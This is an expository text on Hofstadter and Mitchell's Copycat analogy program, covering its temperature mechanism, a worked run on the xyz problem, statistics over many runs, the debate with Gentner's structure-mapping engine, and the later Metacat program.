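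Simulated annealing is a method for finding good solutions to problems with very many possible arrangements. Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi published it in 1983, about a year after Hofstadter had introduced temperature in Jumbo. The method gives each arrangement a cost, tries small changes at random and accepts every change that lowers the cost. It also accepts some changes that raise the cost, with probability

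*p* = e^(−*E* ÷ *T*)

where *E* is the increase in cost and *T* is the temperature. A change that adds 10 to the cost has a 61 per cent chance of acceptance at a temperature of 20, a 14 per cent chance at 5 and a 0.7 per cent chance at 2. The method can therefore climb out of a poor solution early on, but rarely later.

In simulated annealing, the temperature falls on a schedule fixed in advance, regardless of what the search has found. In Copycat, the temperature depends on the current state of the Workspace and can rise or fall. In a discussion recorded in *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence*, Mitchell called Copycat's temperature a feedback mechanism that makes a context-sensitive trade-off between exploring new possibilities and exploiting what the program has already found.

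Under this arrangement, the temperature can fall quickly on an easy problem and rise again if the program gets stuck. However, a coherent but mistaken description also lowers the temperature, which makes rival descriptions less likely to replace it. A fixed schedule would keep the search random for a set time even if the program found such a description early.

### The parallel terraced scan

Hofstadter calls the resulting search a parallel terraced scan. The program explores many possibilities at once, each in stages. The early stages take little computation, so the program can try even unlikely ideas. Later stages take more, and only ideas that did well earlier reach them.

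Suppose there are 100 possible structures. A first look at one takes 1 unit of effort, a careful test takes 5 and building takes 20. If 20 candidates pass the first look and 4 pass the test, the terraced scan takes 100 + 100 + 80 = 280 units. Putting all 100 through every stage would take 2,600. A greedy search, which gives each candidate a first look and then tests and builds only the best-looking one, would take 125, but it would miss any good structure that looks poor at first. The terraced scan uses more effort than the greedy search to reduce this risk.

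The real search is less orderly than this calculation suggests. Codelets from different stages run in a mixed order, and each new structure makes others more or less likely to form. Mitchell and Hofstadter compare a path of exploration to a path through a game of chess, where the player creates the position by making moves. In both, one action can belong to many possible paths. Copycat has only one actual interpretation of the strings at any moment, but scouts constantly test variations on it.

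Mitchell and Hofstadter base their mathematical justification on the "two-armed bandit", a slot machine with two arms whose payoff rates are unknown. They cite John Holland's 1975 result that the best strategy is to keep trying both arms while giving an exponentially increasing share of tries to the arm that seems better. They treat each path of exploration as an arm and the falling temperature as the source of the exponential increase. They conclude that this strategy is optimal whenever there are too many paths to explore in the time available.

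The bandit result gives a reason to keep some effort on unpromising paths, but it does not prove that Copycat's way of dividing the effort is the best one. Pulling one arm doesn't change what the other arm pays, whereas building a structure in Copycat changes the strength of its neighbours and the activation of concepts. Codelets also receive only the program's own estimate of how promising a structure is, not a real payout like a slot machine's. If those estimates are biased, relying on them more and more will make the search worse.

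Hofstadter and Mitchell defend Copycat's use of chance against readers who object to randomness in any model of intelligence. They agree that a program could not write a good melody by throwing dice for each note, but say that Copycat uses chance mainly to decide what to examine, and makes its larger decisions after the temperature has fallen. If two interpretations are still closely matched at that point, they think it hardly matters which one the program chooses.

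### Where the loop fails

Raising the temperature is a crude way out of a dead end, because it weakens good structures along with bad ones. In the *xyz* problem, the most insightful way forward is to build a bridge between *a* and *z*, the two ends of the alphabet. Reaching the dead end makes the node for *z* highly active, which draws attention to "last" and then "first". Even so, Mitchell and Hofstadter reported in 1989 that on most runs the program never built this bridge or soon destroyed it. The high temperature makes the bridge possible but also easy to break.

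Copycat also keeps no record of what it has already tried. After a failure, codelets can rebuild the same bridges and the same rule, and the program may try again to find the successor of *z*. Hofstadter had considered making Jumbo watch for loops in its own behaviour but did not implement this. In his 1984 memo, he predicted that self-watching would be among the most important things to develop once the basic program worked. Marshall later built it into Metacat.

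The loop also depends on many hand-set numbers. Hofstadter expected that changing the values given to concepts would dramatically affect Copycat's performance, and perhaps produce different "cognitive styles". The formulas for urgency, salience, strength and temperature add more numbers, and feedback makes it hard to predict the effect of changing any one of them. The Santa Fe Institute's *AI Models of Conceptual Abstraction and Analogy-Making* (2023), a plan for extending the architecture, lists tuning these numbers among the issues that need more research. A match with human answers is weaker evidence for the mechanism if designers adjust the numbers until the answers look human.

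Randomness also makes bugs harder to find. Huang points out that accidentally swapping two lines of code can alter a whole run. A programmer may notice that the answers come out in the wrong proportions, but cannot write a simple test for the entire program.

Moving to a new domain requires new codelets, which take much more work to write than a new network of concepts. In the Python version by fargonauts, the file that defines what codelets do has 1,124 lines, more than four times as many as the Slipnet's file. Huang suggests that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take, might replace some of this hand-coding. The codelets would correspond to the program's policy for choosing actions, and the Slipnet to its model of how one state leads to another. Huang had not tested the idea and had no method for replacing the Workspace's built-in ways of representing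 letter strings.

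## Copycat at work: one problem solved step by step, and the results over many runs

If *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *xyz* change to? Many people answer *xya*, but Mitchell and Hofstadter excluded this answer so that a solver who tries to replace the last letter with its successor gets stuck at *z* and has to look at the strings differently. The answer they hoped for is *wyz*. The string *abc* is at the beginning of the alphabet and *xyz* is at the end, so one is a kind of mirror image of the other, and moving *x* one step back corresponds to moving *c* one step forward. In the run they recorded in 1989, Copycat found this answer after failing at *z*.

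### How one run reached *wyz*

The run goes through these stages:

1. Codelets link the *a* and *b* of *abc* to the same letters in *abd*, which leaves *c* as the letter that changed. The change from *c* to *d* activates "successor". The program has no built-in preference for reading from left to right, but this activation now gives it one. A proposed predecessor bond between *z* and *y* comes to nothing, and a proposed successor bond takes its place.
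2. A bridge joins *c* to *z* because both are rightmost, and other bridges join *b* to *y* and *a* to *x*. Both strings become successor groups running from left to right. A codelet fills in the rule "Replace the rightmost letter by its successor".
3. The program translates this rule for *xyz*, using the pairs of concepts that underlie the bridges. So far each pair consists of the same concept twice, such as "rightmost" and "rightmost", so the translation changes nothing. The program then looks for the successor of *z* and finds none.
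4. The temperature jumps back up and the bridge from *a* to *x* breaks. Attention turns to *z*, and from there to "last" and "first".
5. After several useless attempts at rearranging things, a codelet proposes a bridge between *a* and *z*. This bridge needs two slippages at once, from "leftmost" to "rightmost" and from "first" to "last". Before the failure, "first" and "last" had seemed neither relevant nor close enough to support it.
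6. The new bridge favours reading *xyz* backwards. The letters *z* and *y* form a predecessor group running from right to left, the bond between *y* and *x* changes direction, and *x* then joins the group.
7. With *a* matched to *z*, the counterpart of *c* is *x*. The program translates its rule again and answers *wyz*.

The original rule stayed the same throughout. Only the translation changed:

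| Concept in *abc* | Counterpart in *xyz* before the failure | Counterpart in *xyz* at the end |
|---|---|---|
| rightmost | rightmost | leftmost |
| successor | successor | predecessor |
| right (direction of reading) | right | left |
| successor group | successor group | predecessor group |
| Translated rule | Replace the rightmost letter by its successor | Replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor |
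| Answer | none | *wyz* |

All four slippages replace a concept with its opposite, and each one makes the others easier, as in the *ijkk* problem. But the doubled letters in *ijkk* suggest the reversal from the start, while in *xyz* nothing prompts the program to try it until the ordinary reading has failed.

### How the other answers arise

This run is not typical. When Mitchell and Hofstadter published it, the program rarely answered *wyz*. Three other answers were more common:

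- *xyd* comes from the rule "Replace the rightmost letter by *d*".
- *xyz* comes from "Replace every *c* by *d*", which leaves a string without a *c* unchanged.
- *yyz* comes from "Replace the leftmost letter by its successor". Here "rightmost" has slipped to "leftmost", but "successor" has stayed as it was.

The first two avoid the problem of *z* by describing the original change more literally. A codelet that writes a rule chooses at random among the available descriptions of the changed letter and its replacement. The choice usually favors abstract descriptions, but less strongly when the temperature is high. The program therefore needs only one different choice of rule to get from the dead end to *xyd*, whereas it has to build and keep the unlikely bridge from *a* to *z* to reach *wyz*.

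In 1988, Hofstadter and Mitchell warned that showing a single run for each problem is somewhat misleading, since other runs often produce different answers.

### Results over many runs

The program's answers hardly vary on a simple problem. Given the target *pqrs*, which poses the same kind of problem as *ijk*, Hofstadter and Mitchell's 1988 version almost always answered *pqrt* and only occasionally *pqrd*.

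Two answers were common for *ssrrqqpp*. The groups in this string run backwards through the alphabet, so the program can either keep the position and reverse the alphabetical relation, giving *ssrrqqoo*, or keep the relation and reverse the position, giving *ttrrqqpp*. Hofstadter and Mitchell regard both readings as reasonable and equally strong. In the run they published, the program failed to choose the second reading only because of "an unlucky throw of the dice". The rigid answers *ssrrqqpq* and *ssrrqqpd* were rare.

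The fullest results are for *mrrjjj*. Mitchell and Hofstadter ran the program about 650 times on this problem for their 1990 paper and got nine different answers. The most frequent was *mrrkkk*, with 291 runs. The table lists all nine, from the most to the least frequent:

| Answer | What changes | Mean final temperature |
|---|---|---|
| *mrrkkk* | The last group moves to the next letter | 42 |
| *mrrjjk* | Only the last letter moves to the next letter | 52 |
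| *mrrjjjj* | The last group grows from three letters to four | 14 |
| *mrrjkk* | The last two *j*'s count as a group and move together | 49 |
| *nrrjjj* | The first letter moves to the next letter | 40 |
| *mrrjjd* | The last letter becomes *d* | 56 |
| *mrrjjj* | Every *c* becomes *d*, but the string has none | 65 |
| *mrrddd* | The last group becomes *d*'s | 54 |
| *drrjjj* | The first letter becomes *d* | 56 |

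According to Mitchell and Hofstadter, most people also answer *mrrkkk*, but many find *mrrjjjj* more satisfying once they have seen it. That answer comes from reading the group lengths as a sequence like *abc* and changing 1-2-3 to 1-2-4.

The recorded run in which "length" faded and then became active again reached *mrrjjjj*, but it came close to a worse answer. After 225 codelets, the program had matched *c* to the whole group *jjj*, and the rule "Replace the rightmost letter by *d*" had just beaten a stronger rule in a random contest. If the run had stopped there, the answer would have been *mrrddd*. But the weak rule had raised the temperature, which made the program unlikely to stop. By the 480th codelet the stronger rule was back, and the program answered *mrrjjjj* soon after the 955th.

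### Why the commonest answer need not be the best

Mitchell and Hofstadter treat an answer's frequency, which depends on how easily codelets arrive at a description, as a measure of how obvious the answer is. They treat a low final temperature as a sign that the program rates the answer highly, since final temperature depends on how coherent the finished description is.

In *mrrjjj*, codelets quickly find the groups *rr* and *jjj*, which is enough to produce the answer *mrrkkk*. But this description is mediocre because it leaves the *m* unconnected to the other letters, so the temperature stays fairly high. The answer *mrrjjjj* gives every letter a place in one sequence, but to find it the program has to notice the length of a group, accept a single letter as a group, and keep "length" active until it has compared all three groups. If, for illustration, each of these steps succeeded half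 the time, only one run in eight would find *mrrjjjj*, however good an answer it is. The program also decides at random when to stop, so many runs end with an acceptable answer before finding a better one.

Mitchell and Hofstadter conclude that obviousness and elegance are independent, but their figures don't quite support this. The four rarest answers also have the four highest temperatures, so the program rarely gives answers it rates badly. The results do show that its most frequent answer is not always the one it rates highest.

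Temperature is also an imperfect measure of an answer's quality. The answer *nrrjjj* has a mean temperature of 40, slightly better than the 42 for *mrrkkk*, although Mitchell and Hofstadter call *nrrjjj* bizarre and few people would prefer it. It comes from matching the *c* at the right end of one string to the *m* at the left end of the other.

Hofstadter and Mitchell built temperature into the program long before they thought of using its final value to rate answers. This counts somewhat in the rating's favour, since they did not design it to match their taste in answers. But deeper concepts make structures stronger, which lowers the temperature, and they set the depths by hand. The low temperature for *mrrjjjj* therefore partly reflects their own preferences.

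### Comparing the program with people

Two comparisons of Copycat's answers with people's came to different conclusions. Mitchell did the first for her 1990 dissertation, testing 32 people on *mrrjjj* and 10 on *kji*. According to Burns and Schreiner, the program could produce the answers people gave most often, but not all of their other answers. How often it gave the answers it could produce also clearly differed from how often people gave them.

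For the second comparison, Burns and Schreiner used answers from the 140 psychology students whose order effects were discussed earlier. Each student chose one best answer to each problem, with no time limit. Burns and Schreiner included only the first problem each student saw, and only answers that Copycat could give. They compared the proportions with those in a thousand runs from Mitchell's dissertation.

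The proportions were close. Burns and Schreiner used a chi-squared test, in which a larger value means a bigger difference between two sets of counts. The value was 2.65 for *kji* and 2.79 for *mrrjjj*, below the thresholds for statistical significance of about 7.8 and 9.5. They could not explain why Mitchell had found a worse match, because her dissertation gave too few details of her procedure.

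Their result is weaker evidence than it looks, because with so few students the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. Leaving out the answers Copycat cannot give also removes some of the clearest differences between the program and people. Of the 74 students who saw *mrrjjj* first, 34 answered *mrrkkk* and 11 answered *mrrjjk*, while the other 29 gave a wide variety of answers. Some students in the experiment answered *mrrkkkk*, which moves the last group to the next letter and makes it one letter longer. Copycat cannot give this answer because it allows only one interpretation of a group at a time.

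Another problem is that Copycat models one person, but Burns and Schreiner tested it against answers from many people. They couldn't practically give one student the same puzzle a thousand times, so they assumed that answers vary among students much as they would within one student. That assumption might be wrong. If half of a group always answered *mrrkkk* and the other half always answered *mrrjjk*, the totals would look the same as those of a single solver who gives each answer half the time.

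Mitchell and Hofstadter had warned against comparing the frequencies strictly, since Copycat is not a theory of how people handle letters. Their position is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test with frequencies, because its defenders can count a match as support and blame a mismatch on people's habits with letters.

Burns and Schreiner therefore also tested a prediction about how one puzzle affects the next. Copycat's main answers to *mrrjjj* have much higher temperatures than *kjh* and *lji*, two of its three main answers to *kji*. This means the program finds less structure in *mrrjjj*. If people build descriptions like Copycat's, a simple description of *mrrjjj* should carry over easily to *kji*, while an elaborate description of *kji* should fit *mrrjjj* badly.

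Of the 34 students who began with *mrrkkk*, 23 went on to answer *kjj*, which applies the same unmodified rule. Of the 14 who began with *kjj*, only 2 went on to answer *mrrkkk*.

In a second experiment, with 104 students, Burns and Schreiner changed the example so that *aabbcc* became *aabbcd*. This made *mrrjjj* an easier target than *kji*, because its six letters line up with the six in the example. The effect reversed, as they had predicted. Of the 17 students who began with *kjj*, 14 went on to *mrrjjk*, but of the 23 who began with *mrrjjk*, only 10 went on to *kjj*.

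The reversal is better evidence than the matching frequencies, because Burns and Schreiner predicted it and it does not depend on leaving out awkward answers. It supports the idea that people build a description of a puzzle and try to reuse it. But Copycat keeps nothing from one problem to the next, and Burns and Schreiner accept that rival models of analogy might explain the effect as well. The result supports an assumption behind Copycat more than it supports codelets, temperature or the Slipnet.

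### Problems chosen by the designers

In 1988, Hofstadter and Mitchell wrote that *xyz* and *mrrjjj* were among the problems that would need additions to the architecture. By 1989 the program was answering *wyz* to the first, and by 1990 *mrrjjjj* to the second. These successes show that a program without a central planner can find subtle answers, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would do on problems its designers had not been working towards.

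The frequencies are open to a similar doubt because the numbers were set by hand. The program matched the people in Mitchell's own survey poorly, which suggests that she had not simply adjusted the numbers until the two agreed. But she and Hofstadter could see the program's answers while developing it, and they had firm views about which were good.

A fairer test would use problems that someone else wrote after the program was finished. Burns and Schreiner's second experiment could have provided one. Nobody had given Copycat the problems based on *aabbcc*, and Burns and Schreiner had answers from 104 people to compare with the program's. They wrote that there was little doubt Copycat would produce some plausible answer, but they did not report running it.

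The totals also cannot show which parts of the program produce its behaviour. Mitchell and Hofstadter emphasise that Copycat can produce very strange answers but seldom does. A much simpler program that picked rules at random, with a preference for abstract ones, might also give mostly sensible answers. To find out what temperature contributes, one could hold it constant, rerun the same problems and see whether *wyz* and *mrrjjjj* became rarer. One could test the changing distances in the Slipnet the same way, by fixing every link at its normal length.

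### Rebuilding the program

An independent version can show whether the results follow from the published design or from some accident of the original code. The original is also hard to run. Mitchell, in *how to get copycat*, offers the source files but warns that they need updates for modern versions of Common Lisp and changes to the graphics for each type of computer. She also points to a Java version by Scott Bolland of the University of Queensland. According to Huang, Marshall ran into the same difficulty when the original was only a few years old, and had to rewrite the code in another dialect of Lisp for Metacat.

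The Python version by fargonauts began as J. Alan Brogan's translation from Java. He consulted the Lisp code or Mitchell's book wherever he could not easily follow the Java. Any mistake in the Java version could still have carried over into the Python, so a program written only from the published description would be a stronger check.

The Python version's documentation includes a sample of ten runs with the target *ppqqrr*:

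| Answer | Runs | Mean time | Mean final temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ppqqss* | 6 | 869 | 23.4 |
| *ppqqrs* | 4 | 439 | 37.3 |

The answer that treats *rr* as a group takes about twice as long to find and ends at a lower temperature. Here, unlike with *mrrjjj*, the more frequent answer is also the one the program rates more highly.

Ten runs are too few to measure frequencies. A program that gave both answers equally often would produce a split at least as uneven as 6 to 4 in about three out of four such samples. The rigid answer *ppqqrs* also seems surprisingly common, given that Hofstadter and Mitchell called such answers rare for *ssrrqqpp*. This could be due to a fault in the translation, a later change to the program or a difference between the two problems. Finding out would require running both versions many times on the same strings. Measuring rare answers would take especially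 many runs, since some turned up only once or twice in Mitchell's thousand.

Even then, researchers could not tell from a difference in frequencies alone what caused it. Huang, who rebuilt Copycat in Racket, another Lisp-family language, wanted to make such differences easier to trace by splitting the program into small functions and testing each one separately. If every function passes and the answers still appear in the wrong proportions, the researcher has good reason to suspect the theory rather than the code.

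## Whether perception can be separated from analogy: the dispute with structure mapping

Copycat describes a puzzle and finds the analogy in one continuous process. Its main rival, structure mapping, starts from two finished descriptions and explains how people align them. The psychologist Dedre Gentner published the theory in 1983. Hofstadter's group attacked it in 1992, arguing that most of the work in making an analogy is finding the right description. Gentner's group replied in 1998.

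### How the Structure-Mapping Engine works

*The Structure-Mapping Engine* (Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner, 1989) describes SME, a program based on structure-mapping theory. The paper divides analogy into three stages: retrieving a similar case (the base) from memory, mapping it onto the present one (the target), and judging whether the result is valid and useful. SME carries out the mapping and rates the result by its structure alone.

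Their main example compares a flow of water with a flow of heat. In the base, a pipe joins a beaker of water to a vial. In the target, a bar joins hot coffee to an ice cube. The program receives these statements:

```
Base: water flow
  cause( greater(pressure(beaker), pressure(vial)),
         flow(beaker, vial, water, pipe) )
  greater(diameter(beaker), diameter(vial))
  liquid(water)
  flat-top(water)

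Target: heat flow
  greater(temperature(coffee), temperature(ice cube))
  flow(coffee, ice cube, heat, bar)
  liquid(coffee)
  flat-top(coffee)
```

The first statement means that water flows from the beaker to the vial through the pipe because the pressure in the beaker is greater. The target has no statement about causes. SME then works as follows:

1. It pairs statements that use the same relation, and then pairs their parts. The temperature comparison pairs with both the pressure comparison and the diameter comparison, because all three use "greater". Relations must be identical to match, but quantities such as pressure and temperature need not be. This step produces 14 local matches.
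2. It works out which matches conflict. Under the one-to-one constraint, no item can have two counterparts. Under parallel connectivity, two statements can correspond only if their parts also correspond, in the same order. If one flow corresponds to the other, water must correspond to heat, so it cannot also correspond to coffee, although both are liquids.
3. It merges compatible matches into the largest consistent alignments it can find. The pressure comparison and the flow fit together. The diameter comparison cannot join them, because the pressure comparison has already taken its only possible counterpart.
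4. It projects inferences. In the base, "cause" connects two statements that now have counterparts, so SME proposes that the difference in temperature causes the flow of heat. This is only a conjecture, which something other than SME has to check.
5. It scores the alignments. Matches that belong to a connected system of relations count for more than isolated ones, a preference Gentner calls systematicity. The alignment of water with heat therefore beats the alignment of water with coffee.

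Experiments support systematicity as a description of people's preferences in analogy. Falkenhainer and colleagues cite findings that adults include relations and leave out simple properties when they interpret an analogy, and judge it sounder when the two cases share a connected system of relations.

SME has no built-in knowledge of water or heat, however, and the preferred alignment depends heavily on the word "cause", which a person put into the base. Falkenhainer and colleagues also mention that the description would have to change if the target were a metal ball-bearing and a marble that differ in how much heat they can hold. The diameter of the beaker would then matter, because it affects how much water the beaker can hold.

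### The case against ready-made descriptions

Chalmers and colleagues argue that this dependence on the description undermines the whole approach. They begin with BACON, a program that rediscovered scientific laws, including Kepler's third law of planetary motion, from data. Before Kepler knew which quantities mattered, he had many kinds of data and many ways of interpreting them, whereas BACON received the relevant numbers in a neat form. They attribute this to its designers' "20-20 hindsight".

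They make the same complaint about SME. Anyone who writes a description for it has to make many somewhat arbitrary choices, and these choices strongly affect the program's performance. They conclude that the designers wrote the descriptions in the published examples at least partly with the intended analogies in mind.

The right description of something depends on what it is being compared with, so writing better descriptions would not solve the problem. Comparing DNA with a zip calls for describing it as two strands that separate, while comparing it with a computer program calls for describing it as coded instructions, and the strands hardly matter. Chalmers and colleagues accept that people probably have one rich representation of DNA in long-term memory, but they argue that each analogy draws on different parts of it.

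Chalmers and colleagues argue that, even in principle, no separate module could supply SME with suitable descriptions of raw situations. What belongs in a description depends on what it is for, and a module without that information could not choose what to include, so they expect that any modular approach to analogy "will ultimately fail". This claim is much stronger than the complaint about SME's examples, which could be badly chosen even if a modular system could do the whole job.

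### The reply from Gentner's group

Forbus and colleagues agree that building descriptions and comparing them affect each other, but they deny that this makes the two inseparable. The heart and lungs also depend on each other, yet physiologists have learned a great deal by studying them as separate systems that interact. Forbus and colleagues propose that the mind alternates between the two processes. A first comparison raises questions, the answers enrich the descriptions, and the mind then compares the enriched descriptions.

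Their main evidence is PHINEAS, Brian Falkenhainer's program for learning physics by analogy, which uses SME as a component. In one example, PHINEAS received a description of how temperatures change when a hot brick goes into cold water. It had no theory of heat, so it searched its memory and found a case in which liquid flowed until two pressures were equal. SME matched the two behaviours, and PHINEAS proposed a new process that equalizes temperatures in the way that liquid flow equalizes pressures.

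The proposal left some details unspecified, such as what the heat flows through. PHINEAS filled in this detail by reasoning that a path for liquid is a kind of connection, and that an immersed brick is in contact with the water. It then simulated the new theory to check whether it explained the original observation. Forbus and colleagues say that Chalmers and colleagues should have discussed PHINEAS, since the SME paper they cited already described it.

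Forbus and colleagues also argue that the complaint about hand-coding applies to Copycat. Its "perception" consists of adding statements about order to a list of letters, and its designers fixed the possible slippages by hand. Forbus's group calls this tailoring the inputs to get particular results, the same practice Hofstadter's group objects to in SME.

They show what such tailoring rules out with a puzzle that crosses domains. If *abc* changes to *abd*, should "Mercury, Venus, Earth" change to "Mercury, Venus, Mars" or to "Mercury, Venus, Jupiter"? SME could choose Mars if it had statements about the order of the letters and the planets' distances from the Sun. Copycat would need someone to write a link between alphabetical order and distance from the Sun beforehand.

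Forbus and colleagues deny that SME uses only tiny descriptions. By their count, Copycat builds 15 relations among 9 objects when it solves the *ijk* problem, while PHINEAS uses 88 relations among 11 objects in an example about heat. They answer the charge about size with these figures, but a long description can be chosen as carefully as a short one. Their more relevant point is that other programs, written for other purposes, produced some of SME's descriptions.

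### How well the two arguments hold up

PHINEAS is a good counterexample to the claim that modular systems must fail. It arrives at a theory of heat flow that nobody gave it, relying largely on a general-purpose matcher. Copycat itself is also awkward for that claim because, as Forbus and colleagues point out, Mitchell's 1993 book divides the program into parts that build descriptions and parts that compare them. If two modules exchange results after every small step, it is hard to say what calling them inseparable would mean.

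The weaker complaint about ready-made descriptions still applies to PHINEAS. The program received the brick's behaviour as changes in temperature, so someone had already decided that temperature was the relevant property. Its memory was also organised under headings such as "two quantities approach each other". That heading covers both the brick in water and the equalising pressures, so it supplies much of the resemblance that a person would have to notice. Forbus and colleagues concede that this way of searching memory is the least psychologically plausible part of the program.

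SME's flexibility has a similar limit. It cannot match "Fred is louder than Gina" with "Bruno is bigger than Peewee" if the descriptions use the relations "louder" and "bigger". It can if both descriptions use the relation "greater than" to compare Fred's loudness with Gina's and Bruno's size with Peewee's. Forbus and colleagues offer this as an example of flexibility, and it does allow analogies between domains that nobody has linked in advance. But success depends on which of two equivalent wordings the program receives, which is what Chalmers and colleagues had complained about.

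The planet puzzle doesn't settle the matter either. A person could recode the planets as letters so that Copycat could solve it, but they would already have made most of the analogy by recoding them. Writing both orders as "greater than" statements for SME also supplies part of the analogy, but a smaller part, because SME still has to find the correspondence.

Gentner's group prefers to handle mismatched wordings by re-representation, breaking a relation that fails to match into parts that might. They connect this with an experiment in which four-year-olds had to decide whether black-grey-black goes with big-little-big or with big-big-little. At first the children chose at random. They saw the match after intensive practice within one dimension, or after learning words for patterns such as symmetry.

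The group has also used SME to model how children shift from matching similar objects to matching relations. It could explain the shift by changing what the simulated child knew, without changing the matching process. This supports treating matching as a separate process, but it also means that most of what develops is the child's way of describing things, which SME takes as given. A program that re-represents still has to decide which relations to break up and how. This is the original problem on a smaller scale, although a failed match at least shows the program where to look.

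An early reviewer of *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies* asked whether Copycat passes the tests its designers set for other programs. Hofstadter had objected that SME would run just as well if its labels for water and ice read "A" and "B". He thought Copycat differed because an observer who saw an unnamed node become active whenever successors appeared would soon work out what it stood for. The reviewer replied that an observer who saw an unnamed symbol alongside "water" and "ice" might likewise work out that it meant "melts". Copycat's node does respond to something outside the network, the order of the letters in a string, but the designers supplied that order too.

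### What the psychological evidence can decide

A 1993 experiment by Douglas Medin and colleagues comes closest to addressing whether perception can be separated from analogy. People listed what two drawings had in common. One drawing showed a creature whose hand had either three or four prongs, depending on whether one counted an odd-sized bump. People said it had three prongs when they compared it with a three-pronged creature, and four when they compared it with a four-pronged one.

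The comparison therefore affected what people saw. This rules out the view that perception finishes before comparison starts, but neither side holds that view. Hofstadter's group can explain the result by saying that the comparison shapes the description as it forms. Forbus and colleagues suggest that people first register only bumps, and that the comparison then leads them to look at the drawing again and decide which bumps count. Choosing between these accounts would require tracking the description as it forms, but a list of common features records only the end of the process.

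Evidence about memory is harder for Hofstadter's group to explain. Surface resemblance largely determines which similar cases people recall, but when they have both cases in front of them, they pay much more attention to shared relations. So people often fail to recall a useful analogy that they would readily accept if someone pointed it out. Gentner's group models this with MAC/FAC, a program that makes a quick, crude pass through memory and then runs SME on the few cases that remain.

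A theory that treats recognising apples, being reminded of old situations and making deep analogies as the same process has to explain why reminding relies so much more on surface similarity than comparison does. Copycat offers no explanation because it has no memory of past situations to search. This difference is evidence for separating retrieval from mapping, but the 1992 paper was mainly about whether mapping can be separated from building descriptions. Evidence for the first separation makes the second more plausible but does not establish it.

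People also have to choose between kinds of similarity. In one pair of pictures, a robot repairs something in the first and a person repairs a robot in the second. People match either the two robots or the two repairers, and they don't mix the two schemes. SME produces both alignments and usually ranks the match between repairers higher. ACME, another program that matches ready-made descriptions, blends them. This supports SME's consistency rules over ACME's, but it provides little evidence about Copycat, which cannot take either picture as input.

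The two groups also disagree about how to test a model. Hofstadter believes researchers can check whether a program rates the same answers as obvious or elegant as people do by talking casually with a few friends, without averaging the responses of many volunteers. Forbus and colleagues object that this makes it hard for researchers to discover their mistakes, and that people cannot observe most of their own mental processes. Their argument is stronger. One of Hofstadter's own criteria is that earlier problems should shift the program's answers as they shift people's, and Copycat fails it because it stores nothing from one problem to the next.

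### Sketches and larger tasks

Some later work on structure mapping brought the two sides closer. The original SME compared two fixed descriptions. *Incremental Structure-Mapping* (1994) introduced a version that can extend an existing alignment when new information arrives about either case. This lets a system start comparing two cases before it has finished describing them, as Copycat does, although something must still supply the new information.

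CogSketch, a later system built around SME, works out spatial relations from drawings, such as which object is above another, and passes them to SME. Researchers have used it on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which one completes a pattern of shapes. Working out relations from drawings provides some of the perception that Chalmers and colleagues asked for. But CogSketch also relies on conceptual labels for the drawn objects, so it treats a sketched cup as a cup because of its label.

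Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017) set out to go beyond modelling analogy "in isolation, on local tasks". They describe extensions that let SME work alongside other processes in visual reasoning, textbook problems and moral decisions. They say that research had largely neglected such tasks, which partly concedes the point to the critics of 1992. But they keep the separate matcher and use the range of tasks to argue that one matching process serves them all.

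### A ranking by cognitive plausibility

In *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, Donvito and Lieto (2026) compare several systems on how closely their mechanisms follow psychological theory, how general they are, and how well their performance matches people's. To score the first, they check each system for six mechanisms and add up the weights of those it has. Four of the six come from structure mapping. The other two come from a theory that treats a metaphor as a statement about categories, so that "my lawyer is a shark" puts the lawyer in a category of vicious beings.

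| Mechanism | Weight | SME and CogSketch | MET-CL | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one mapping | 0.1 | yes | no | no |
| Parallel connectivity | 0.1 | yes | no | no |
| Systematicity | 0.3 | yes | no | no |
| Projected inferences | 0.1 | yes | no | yes |
| Forming a category | 0.3 | no | yes | no |
| Selecting relevant properties | 0.1 | no | yes | no |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

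MET-CL is a program that generates metaphors by combining concepts. The language models are GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Donvito and Lieto say in their discussion that MET-CL projects inferences, but they do not give it the point for this. That point would raise its total to 0.5.

These scores favour structure mapping by design. SME gets full marks on the four mechanisms that its designers set out to build, and those carry 60 per cent of the weight. Copycat is not in the comparison, and none of the six mechanisms concerns where a description comes from. CogSketch, which works out spatial relations from a drawing, therefore gets the same structural score as SME, which needs those relations supplied as input.

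## Later programs by the group: self-watching, Bongard problems, letterforms and sequences

Copycat kept nothing from one problem to the next, and its results on letter strings left open whether its architecture would work on anything else. Hofstadter's students worked on both limitations. One student extended Copycat within the letter domain, while others applied codelets and shifting concepts to pictures, typefaces, table settings, numbers and melodies. Some of these projects began before Copycat or ran alongside it.

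### Metacat: a record of its own run

When Copycat works on the *xyz* problem, it tries to take the successor of *z* about nine times per run on average, and in some runs twenty or thirty times. Marshall contrasts this with people, who tend to try something else or lose interest after a few failures. He built Metacat to detect this kind of repetition and change course, an ability he calls self-watching.

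Metacat keeps all of Copycat's parts and adds three more:

- The Themespace holds themes, which sum up what many structures have in common. The theme "string position: opposite", for example, covers bridges that join the left end of one string to the right end of another. A theme's activation runs from −100 to +100. When a theme is strongly positive, codelets favour structures that fit it, and when it is strongly negative, they avoid them.
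- The Temporal Trace lists the main events of the current run, such as a new rule, an important slippage or a failure. In one example, a run of 1,558 codelets left a record of just 12 events.
- The Episodic Memory stores descriptions of answers and failures, and keeps them for later problems.

Some of Metacat's codelets search the Trace for patterns, much as other codelets, like those in Copycat, search the strings for patterns such as two identical neighbouring letters. Metacat can find that several failures involved the same letter, the same rule and similar themes. It then temporarily gives one or more of those themes a negative activation, so that codelets cannot easily rebuild the structures that led to the failures. Hofstadter calls this "jootsing", from "jumping out of the system".

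One of Marshall's runs on the *xyz* problem went like this:

1. Metacat matched *abc* to *xyz* from left to right, tried to take the successor of *z* and failed. It rebuilt the same structures and failed again after 904 codelets and after 1,031.
2. After 1,197 codelets, a watching codelet found that all three failures shared the theme "string position: identity", which means that each letter corresponds to the letter in the same position. It made this theme negative.
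3. The bridges from *a* to *x* and from *c* to *z* gave way to bridges from *a* to *z* and from *c* to *x*. The concept "opposite" became highly active.
4. The suppression of the theme ended after 1,718 codelets, and the bridge from *c* to *x* soon broke. After 2,001 codelets, another watching codelet suppressed the same theme again.
5. The program now registered that *a* is the first letter of the alphabet and *z* the last. It matched the two strings as mirror images and answered *wyz* after 2,170 codelets.

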